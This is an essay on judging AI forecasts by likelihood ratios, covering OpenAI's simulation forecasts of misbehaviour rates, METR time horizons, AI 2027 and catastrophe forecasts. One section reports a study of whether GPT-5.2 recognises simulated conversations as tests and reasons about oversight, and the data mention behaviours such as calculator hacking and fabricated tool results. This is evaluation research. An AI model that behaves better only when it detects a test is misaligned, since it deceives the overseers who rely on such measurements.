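Across all 20 forecasts, the simulation's skill score relative to persistence is about 0.05, or almost none, if error is measured as the logarithm of the factor by which a forecast missed. The score is about 0.25 for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It is about −1.2 for the other nine, because persistence was nearly right and the simulation's forecasts were further off.

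Taken literally, the log scores favour persistence much more strongly. The tiny difference per reply adds up to hundreds of bits over about 700,000 replies. Nobody should update that much, because the calculation treats "127 per 100,000" as meaning exactly 127, when the forecasters would surely have allowed for some error. If they had published a range, the ratio would be far smaller. The total also depends heavily on single behaviours, and the log scores would favour the simulation if fabricated facts were left out.

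### The 92% headline

The most quoted result is about whether each behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing the new model's simulated rate with its predecessor's, and were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its key points without conditions. In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues state the main condition, that the rate had to change at least 1.5-fold, but attribute the figure to their "GPT-5.4 study".

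The 92% represents 12 correct forecasts out of 13, and only four of the 13 are about GPT-5.4. The team made the other nine, about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, retrospectively. When the researchers also included behaviours that challenging prompts don't cover, still counting only large changes, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The paper lists all 27 cases in which both methods could make a prediction (nine behaviours across three releases), so readers can group them differently. The last column below gives the Bayes factor for the theory that the simulation is better than chance, with its accuracy equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, over the theory that it is a coin flip. The calculation for each row assumes that the cases in it are independent and that the simulation has the same chance of being right in each.

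| Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 90 |
| Rate changed less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0.5 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2.7 |
| Simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 |

It makes sense to look at large changes because they matter most and the direction of a tiny change is mostly noise. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't assume that a new forecast is 92% likely to have the right direction. Looking only at large changes also removes the cases in which "no change" was a good forecast, which is why the simulation looks so much better here than it did against persistence.

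The last row avoids this problem because its cases are selected by the size of the forecast change, which a developer knows in advance. The simulation was right in 10 of these 12 cases, and challenging prompts were right in 6. So the selection of cases for the headline result explains part of that result, but probably not all of it.

For a single correct prediction, the headline figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.5, or about 1.8 (0.9 bits), against a coin flip and 0.92/0.54, or 1.7 (0.8 bits), against challenging prompts. Over all 27 cases, the ratios fall to about 1.5 (0.6 bits) and 1.25 (0.3 bits). For GPT-5.4, the only model for which the team made forecasts without seeing the outcomes, the ratio against challenging prompts is exactly 1 (0 bits).

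Extremism also accounts for much of the simulation's lead. Every model passed every challenging prompt on extremism. The paper counts each of these ties as a miss, which seems fair because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. On the other eight behaviours, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and challenging prompts were right in 16.

Another simple baseline, always predicting that the last change would reverse, would have been right about seven of the eight large changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the same number as the simulation. Rates often moved back and forth between releases. Hateful replies, for example, went from 11 per 100,000 to 38, then 18, then 39. Nobody proposed this rule beforehand, and over all 18 cases for those two models it was right 11 times, compared with 13 for the simulation, so its success on the large changes may have been luck. It would still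 be a sensible baseline to register for the next model.

### How many separate hits

The Bayes factor of 90 is calculated as if the 13 large changes were independent, but they aren't. Some of the behaviours overlap. OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) because they partly overlapped, yet both appear among the 13 cases for GPT-5.1. The same behaviours also recur from one release to the next.

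More importantly, most of the large changes within each release went in the same direction. Four of the five were increases with GPT-5.1, three of the four were decreases with GPT-5.2, and three of the four were increases with GPT-5.4. Three correct guesses about whether each new model would be looser or stricter than the last would therefore have predicted the direction of ten of the 13 changes. If the simulation's success amounts to three correct guesses, its Bayes factor over a coin flip is below 4. The right figure is probably between 4 and 90, and narrowing that range much would require knowing how the behaviours influence one another.

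### Recognising the simulation

The forecasts would also be less useful if models could tell that a simulated conversation wasn't real and behaved better as a result. To check for this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test, and searched its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about how someone might be overseeing it.

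| | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests included programming and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for deception and cheating. GPT-5.2 could usually recognise them from obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, unsurprisingly, since they are real conversations up to the last reply. The result is evidence mainly against the view that replayed conversations would be easy to recognise.

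That expectation is more reasonable when a model works with files and other tools, because the tools' outputs then have to be simulated too. In a separate experiment with coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original code and records of earlier tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

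### Common and rare behaviour

The correct forecasts give some support to the claim that replaying recent conversations reveals large changes in fairly common behaviour, provided that people use the new model much as they used the old one. The forecasts get worse when the replayed conversations are less similar to those people have with the new model. When the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

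More releases would show whether the April version of the simulation was accurate or just lucky. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI published forecasts for the next model, called the method experimental and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. But by July the company had changed the simulation so much that, according to its GPT-5.6 card, it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes. They are therefore not evidence for or against the simulation's accuracy. In the July card, OpenAI published new forecasts, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, and promised to prioritise checking such forecasts.

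The registered forecasts also included a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The team found none. Of the two earlier releases they studied in retrospect, GPT-5.1 had introduced calculator hacking and GPT-5.2 had introduced nothing new. A forecaster using only that base rate would have given the prediction a 50% chance, so its success favours the team's forecast over the base rate by at most a factor of two, or one bit. The evidence is weaker if the search could have missed a new behaviour. The team assumed that the search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, but they could test it on only one known example, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

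The simulation provides almost no information about failures much rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which is roughly where OpenAI puts its limit. Suppose a model did something catastrophic once in every ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no example, compared with 100% if the model never did it. Finding no example therefore favours the safer model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, or 0.14 bits. Accurate forecasts of harassment or invented tool results don't add to that evidence unless there is some reason to think the rare failure has the same causes.

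## Predicting that the next model will be better

Nearly everyone with a view about AI expects the next model to be better than the last one. People who foresee a fast takeoff expect it, as do those who foresee steady progress and those who believe in slow diffusion, the view that models will keep improving but the economy will take decades to make full use of them. Even someone who thinks progress is running out should expect most new models to score higher, because companies have little reason to release a model worse than the one they already sell.

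Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory of rapid progress gives a 98% chance that the next model will score higher on an agreed measure, and a plateau theory gives 90%. If the model does score higher, the likelihood ratio is 98/90, or 1.09, which is 0.12 bits of evidence for rapid progress. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, which would require 36 independent correct predictions. Against a trend forecast that gives 97%, it would require 293. A single wrong prediction would shift the odds 2.3 bits toward the plateau theory, which would cancel about 19 correct ones.

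The correct predictions probably wouldn't be independent either. Suppose the plateau theorist's extra doubt is entirely about whether progress has already stopped. Once the first new model turns out better, that doubt is gone, and they give every later model the same 98% as everyone else. The total evidence then stays at 0.12 bits, however many later models are also better.

### Forecasts of a wall

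Some well-known people did forecast a plateau, and continued progress counts against that forecast. In late 2024, AI researchers argued about whether scaling had "hit a wall". That November, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had plateaued.

Sutskever was talking about one method, and he may have been right. In early 2026 AI Futures Project estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. But models kept getting much better, though many people had taken the wall to mean that they wouldn't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.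 It rose from about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to nearly five hours for its Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

Hardly anyone who said progress would hit a wall gave a date, a measure and a probability, so we can only guess how much evidence their failed predictions provide. If someone who believed in the wall had given a 30% chance that the horizon would at least double in 2025, and someone who expected progress to continue had given 95% (both figures are invented), the doubling would favour the second view by a ratio of 3.2, or 1.7 bits, which is as much evidence as 14 of the easy hits.

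Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9.3% probability to the result that AI later achieved on competition mathematics. A rival who had given it 50% would have gained 2.4 bits over them. However, the superforecasters were predicting slower progress rather than a plateau.

An open-ended forecast of a slowdown loses much less when progress continues. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would "likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027". Suppose "likely" meant 70%, split evenly between the two years, which leaves a 65% chance of no slowdown in 2026. If 2026 does end without one, a rival who gave that outcome 95% gains only 0.5 bits of evidence, and the forecast could still come true in 2027.

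### Continuation or acceleration

Predicting that the next model will be better leaves open how much better it will be. A prediction about its time horizon can be more precise because time horizons grow at a measurable rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures them. METR gives each model over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert takes. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80%. The AI typically spends several times less time on a task than the human expert does.

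In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra extends three past growth rates to the end of 2026, starting each time from a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

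A forecast of 43 hours implies faster progress than the trend since 2019, but it matches the trend since 2024. "Progress will accelerate" is therefore a definite prediction only if the forecaster names the doubling time that progress will beat.

Cotra's own median forecast in January 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By February she thought this was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. By then she had seen results for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and examples of AI agents building things like a web browser.

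The horizon measurement alone would hardly have justified such a large change. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised set of tasks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, the 212-day trend implied a horizon of 6.8 hours and the 118-day trend 8.3 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, the measurement could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. If both forecasts allow for errors of that size, the measurement favours the faster trend by a factor of only about 1.2.

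A later measurement would distinguish the two trends better, because their forecasts diverge over time. If METR measured 43 hours at the end of the year, the same calculation would favour the faster trend by a factor of 2.6. If typical errors were only a factor of 1.5, it would favour that trend by a factor of 17.

The measurements have become less precise, however. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November METR published a new version of the chart with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable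 Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Predicting the doubling time would probably give forecasters a clearer result than predicting the horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, as METR (2026) found when it revised its task set in January. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

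Some doublings of a model's time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time could hide a real acceleration once models have passed the 30-minute mark.

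Forecasts of acceleration can also fail. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of about eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, while a graph published with *AI 2027* showed a curve reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Another commenter in the thread called this strong evidence against the scenario's model.

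But the graph contained an error. AI Futures Project later found that the 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model behind the scenario. Readers in August 2025 were right to treat GPT-5 as evidence against the published curve. It is less clear how strongly GPT-5 counted against the theory, because the theory implied a different curve that readers had not seen.

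Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The best when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, so the forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate for 2019 to 2025. The faster rate since 2024 would have given 6.7 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This favoured forecasts based on the faster rate, but the prediction that the next model would be better was correct at either rate.

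### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many predictions more specific than "the next model will be better". Its authors reported that progress on the quantitative ones in 2025 was at 65% of the predicted pace, averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those are about computing power. The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

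In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. By then the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been surprisingly slow. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that actual progress was getting closer to what the scenario predicted.

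A trend forecast made in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, would also have got several of the graded items right. The last column below is a reconstruction of that forecast.

| *AI 2027*'s prediction for 2025 | Result | Trend or no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion | About $18 billion |
| Coding time horizon follows the model's central curve | 1.04 times the pace | Close, at the doubling time since 2024 |
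| Agents that use a computer struggle to attract users | Correct | The same |
| Agents are unreliable in practice | Broadly correct | The same |
| Developers train models to follow a written specification | Correct | Already true |
| Models could substantially help people make bioweapons | OpenAI and Anthropic raised their risk ratings | Unclear |

The revenue forecast extends the OpenAI growth rate given in the AI Digest survey's materials. If the time horizon doubled every 118 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, it would reach about four hours by late November, and METR measured nearly five for Opus 4.5. The long-run doubling time of 212 days would have given two hours, so this correct prediction favours *AI 2027* over the long-run trend.

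AI Futures Project acknowledges that the prediction about written specifications was already true at publication and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Anyone reading the news would have predicted the same thing, so the likelihood ratio between the forecaster and such a reader is 1.

The bioweapons item looks like the best evidence in the table. In the AI Digest survey a few months earlier, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for this group of risks. If *AI 2027* had given 80% (an invented figure), the ratio would be 2.7, or 1.4 bits. The comparison is rough because the scenario was about what models could do, not about ratings.

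The scenario also had misses. For example, its leading company was three to nine months ahead of the others, but AI Futures Project now estimates the real lead at zero to two months. Because the scenario gives no probabilities, nobody can combine its hits and misses into one ratio.

*AI 2027* differs from a trend forecast mostly in its account of 2026 and 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress runs far ahead of the old trend. Its authors wrote in early 2026 that even by the end of that year it would be hard to be highly confident whether this takeoff would begin in 2027.

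### The speed-up at Anthropic

The first strong evidence of such a speed-up appeared in November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

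In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's report to imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. A rival forecaster who had given it a 50% chance would gain at least 3.6 bits over that model, as much as from 30 correct easy predictions. The team moved its forecasts for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

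However, METR's figure is an estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The comparison should therefore use the probability of METR's report, not of the speed-up itself. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up like this if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The report would then have a probability of 45% under the rival and about 13% under the team's model, and the ratio would fall from 12.5 to 3.5.

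Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the influential forecasts are far too aggressive. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. An extrapolation of METR's chart put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, but by his figures the horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies.

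Both findings could be true, since they concern different companies and different kinds of task, and Naam discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. His data give some support to people who predicted a large gap between benchmarks and real work. They don't favour someone who predicted only that models would improve, because the models in his data improved too.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

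Anthropic made a much bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Greenblatt gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

Anthropic hadn't given its forecast a probability or a rule for judging it, so Greenblatt supplied both. He took "we expect" to mean around 50%. He would call the forecast clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

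With those probabilities, a hit would favour Anthropic over Greenblatt by a factor of 0.50/0.06 = 8.3 (3.1 bits), while a miss would favour Greenblatt by a factor of 0.94/0.50 = 1.9 (0.9 bits). Anthropic would gain about as much support from this one hit as from 25 correct predictions that the next model would be better.

Greenblatt also wanted signs that people could check earlier. Working backwards from March 2027, he suggested that if Anthropic was right, AI should be speeding up research engineers by a factor of 1.8 in March 2026, almost 3 in June and about 5 in September. By December it should be able to do virtually all research engineering without help, and by February 2027 virtually all AI research. Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set these milestones, so missing one would count against the company's view only as far as that view implied it.

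As of early December 2026, the forecast has not been resolved. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, well above the September milestone. She calculates that a speed-up of roughly 10 times would be needed to explain METR's finding. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. But METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

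Greenblatt's main argument for 6% was that powerful AI by early 2027 would need progress far above trend. The trend he used implied an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and the Mythos preview passed that in May. This weakens his argument, though a three-hour horizon on software tasks is still far short of a Nobel Prize winner's abilities. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If Anthropic's forecast comes true, someone who adopts it today would deserve less credit than Anthropic, because rival forecasts are now closer to it.

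### Models will still hallucinate

Sceptics can predict just as safely that the next model will still make things up. As with Marcus's forecast about hallucinations, being right is very weak evidence. If a sceptic gives the prediction 99% and an optimist gives it 95% (invented figures again), a correct result provides 0.06 bits of evidence, and it would take 73 independent correct predictions like this to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. The wording also makes the prediction hard to fail, since one false statement among millions of replies is enough to make it true.

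An enthusiast who predicts that each new model will be better than the last and a sceptic who predicts that each will still hallucinate can both be right every time. Both may feel vindicated, although neither has predicted anything the other doubted.

This kind of correct prediction also doesn't distinguish sceptics from people who expect a fast takeoff. *AI 2027*, which forecasts a fast takeoff, predicted that the agents of 2025 would be "in practice unreliable". Its authors graded this broadly accurate, though they said coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected.

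A prediction about a flaw can carry weight if it gives a rate or specifies which abilities will lag and by how much. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but the rate rose. If a sceptic had publicly predicted that the rate wouldn't fall by half, the result would have been real evidence for their view over that of anyone who trusted the simulation.

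Judgement is a promising area for such predictions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Many people who expect a fast takeoff needn't have been surprised either, since Greenblatt's timeline for powerful AI also had other abilities lagging behind AI research.

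They would disagree more about how long the gap will last. Suppose METR repeats the exercise in November 2027. A sceptic might give a 60% chance that its staff will again find no AI-designed evaluation useful, and someone who expects AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 might give 10%. If the sceptic was right, that prediction would provide 2.6 bits of evidence, more than the combined evidence from 40 correct predictions that models would still hallucinate.

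## Predicting that no catastrophe will occur

Anyone who predicts each year that AI won't destroy humanity in the next twelve months has been right every time so far. But most people who worry about such a catastrophe also think it unlikely in any particular year, so their forecasts have been almost as accurate.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The group concerned about AI gave a 20% chance, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The term covered human extinction and a collapse so severe that the population or the economy stayed tiny for a million years.

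If the risk is the same every year, the concerned group's estimate is equivalent to about 0.29% a year and the sceptics' to about 0.0015%. The table shows the probability each group would then have given to no catastrophe occurring.

| Period without a catastrophe | Concerned group | Sceptics | Likelihood ratio for the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 99.71% | 99.998% | 1.003 |
| May 2023 to December 2026 | 98.97% | 99.994% | 1.01 |
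| May 2023 to the end of 2100 | 80% | 99.88% | 1.25 |

The years so far provide about 0.015 bits of evidence for the sceptics. A reader who thought in 2023 that the two groups were equally likely to be right should now give the sceptics 50.3%. If nothing happens before 2100, that should rise to 55.5%, so even someone who lived to see it would have little reason to say that the concerned group had been wrong. (A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by a factor of 167, though there might be nobody left to work it out.)

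### Early and late risk

Assuming a constant yearly risk probably exaggerates how much the first few years count. People who worry about AI mostly worry about systems more capable than today's, and the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. Suppose one of them had given a catastrophe a 0.1% chance of happening before December 2026 and a 19.9% chance of happening later. The ratio for the years so far would fall from 1.01 to 1.0009. If they had thought a catastrophe impossible before 2027, the quiet years would very slightly favour them over the sceptics, who had allowed for a tiny risk in that period.

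Forecasts of high near-term risk have done much worse. Someone who said in May 2023 that there was a 50% chance of catastrophe before December 2026 gave the actual outcome, no catastrophe, half the probability that the sceptics gave it, and someone who said 90% gave it a tenth.

If a forecast of catastrophe has a deadline, each year that passes without a catastrophe makes the forecast only slightly less likely to come true at first, but much less likely near the end. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years and thinks each year equally likely. After one year without a catastrophe, they should still put the chance of one before the deadline at 89%, and after five years at 82%. After nine years they should put it at 47%, and if the tenth year also passes without one, the forecast has failed. The forecaster can fairly say after two or three years that they have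 seen little evidence against their forecast, but not after nine.

### The rule for silent periods

For rare events that happen independently of one another, there is a simple rule for what their absence is worth. If a theory implies that μ such events should happen on average in some period, it gives a probability of e^−μ to none happening, where e is about 2.718. Dividing one theory's probability by its rival's gives:

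likelihood ratio from silence = e^(events the rival expected − events the theory expected)

If no catastrophe occurs, each additional event that the rival predicted multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.7, which adds 1.4 bits of evidence. The concerned group's 20% corresponds to 0.22 expected events by 2100, so the absence of a catastrophe by then would yield a ratio of only 1.25. If a rival had predicted three events and a theory none, the ratio would be 20.

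A long enough period without a catastrophe can be very strong evidence that the risk is low. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall about natural extinction risks such as asteroids. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 7 in 100,000, the expected number of extinctions in that time would be 14, compared with 0.002 if the risk was one in 100 million. Human survival favours the lower figure by a factor of e^14, or about a million. But AI hasn't existed long enough for a similar calculation to reveal much about its risks.

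Accidents involving driverless cars, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers injure someone once every million miles, and that the makers of a driverless car claim it causes injuries and deaths at a fifth of the human rate. Over 10 million miles, the car should have about two injury crashes if the claim is true and ten if it is only as safe as a human driver. A result of exactly two would be about 120 times as likely if the claim were true. But if human drivers kill someone only once every 100 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes over the same distance is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it isn't. A record of no deaths would be only 1.08 times as likely if the claim were true, so the same 10 million miles that gave strong evidence about injuries would give almost none about deaths.

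The rule can overstate the evidence against a rival who is unsure about the rate. A rival might expect three events on average because they see a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, with six events likely, and a 50% chance that it is safe, with none. They would give a probability of about 50% to no events occurring, so that outcome would count against them by a factor of 2, not 20. Much disagreement about AI is like this. A person who gives catastrophe a 20% chance may think that AI is either very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, without knowing which.

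### The guard who always says it's the wind

The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a shop that almost nobody would want to rob. Whenever he hears a noise, he checks, and it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock labelled "there are no robbers".

The guard's reports carry no evidential weight because he would make the same report if there were a robber, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A second guard who does check might notice 90% of robbers and raise a false alarm over 1% of harmless noises. She would be right only 99.0% of the time, a worse record than the first guard's, as Sergeant Finley's was with tornadoes. But when she says it was the wind, the chance of a robber falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and when she raises the alarm, it rises to about 8%.

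Alexander also describes an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally get worried. Others secretly consult a rock with "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen promotes whoever has the better record, and after a few centuries all her advisers consult the rock. With those odds, the message has a 61% chance of being right every year for 500 years, so an adviser who knows nothing and always repeats it will probably have a perfect record.

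The habit can also make people too confident. Someone who thinks there is a 99.9% chance that nothing is wrong might raise it to 99.999% after asking several experts who all agree. If the experts were all using the same rule of thumb, the figure should have stayed at 99.9%.

This does not mean that sceptics about AI catastrophe are like the guard. Those who gave 0.12% had typically spent about 80 hours on the project, and they may have very good reasons for their estimate. But their case has to rest on those reasons rather than on their record of correct predictions since 2023, because someone who had never thought about AI would have the same record.

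### What failure-free testing can show

Engineers use the "rule of three" for a similar problem. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. At that rate, one would expect three failures in n trials, and the probability of seeing none is e^−3, or about 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

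Applied to the three and a half years since the forecasts, the rule permits a yearly risk of catastrophe as high as 56%. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't rule it out. People reject a figure that high for other reasons, such as what the models of those years could and couldn't do.

Counting conversations instead of years as trials gives billions of trials and a much lower bound, but it doesn't make the future any safer. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the bound is three per billion, which still allows for three catastrophes in the next billion.

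In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed how severe this problem is for software that people's lives depend on. A commonly quoted requirement for critical systems in passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

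They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of doing so for another 1,000. Its chance of running perfectly for another million hours is about 0.1%. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first need to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

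Anyone who claims more confidence than this must be relying on something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several other sources of confidence, including the record of earlier products built in the same way. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product will fall short. This estimate also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and there was no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Their objection applies more strongly to AI, because developers release each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

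Rare faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. American telephone switches had reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far more hours of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted. They also complain that people had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect.

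### Alarms that came to nothing

Sceptics sometimes argue that people have been raising the alarm about AI for years and have always been wrong. A common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 because it was worried about misuse.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) made a modest forecast. It listed ways people could misuse language models, including writing misleading news articles, impersonating others and automating spam. It gave no probability that anyone would misuse GPT-2 in these ways, and did not mention a catastrophe. OpenAI called its decision not to release the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that others would be able to reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give researchers and governments more time to discuss what to do.

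OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August, it predicted that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". When it published the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI still expected misuse to become more likely as models became more coherent.

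So nine months without noticeable misuse was weak evidence against OpenAI's caution. Suppose a worried observer had given a 20% chance of noticeable misuse by November and a relaxed one had given 2%. The absence of misuse favours the relaxed observer by a ratio of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The precaution also made misuse harder, because nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could misuse the full model in that period unless they built their own copy. The result was therefore little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

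#### The case for counting them

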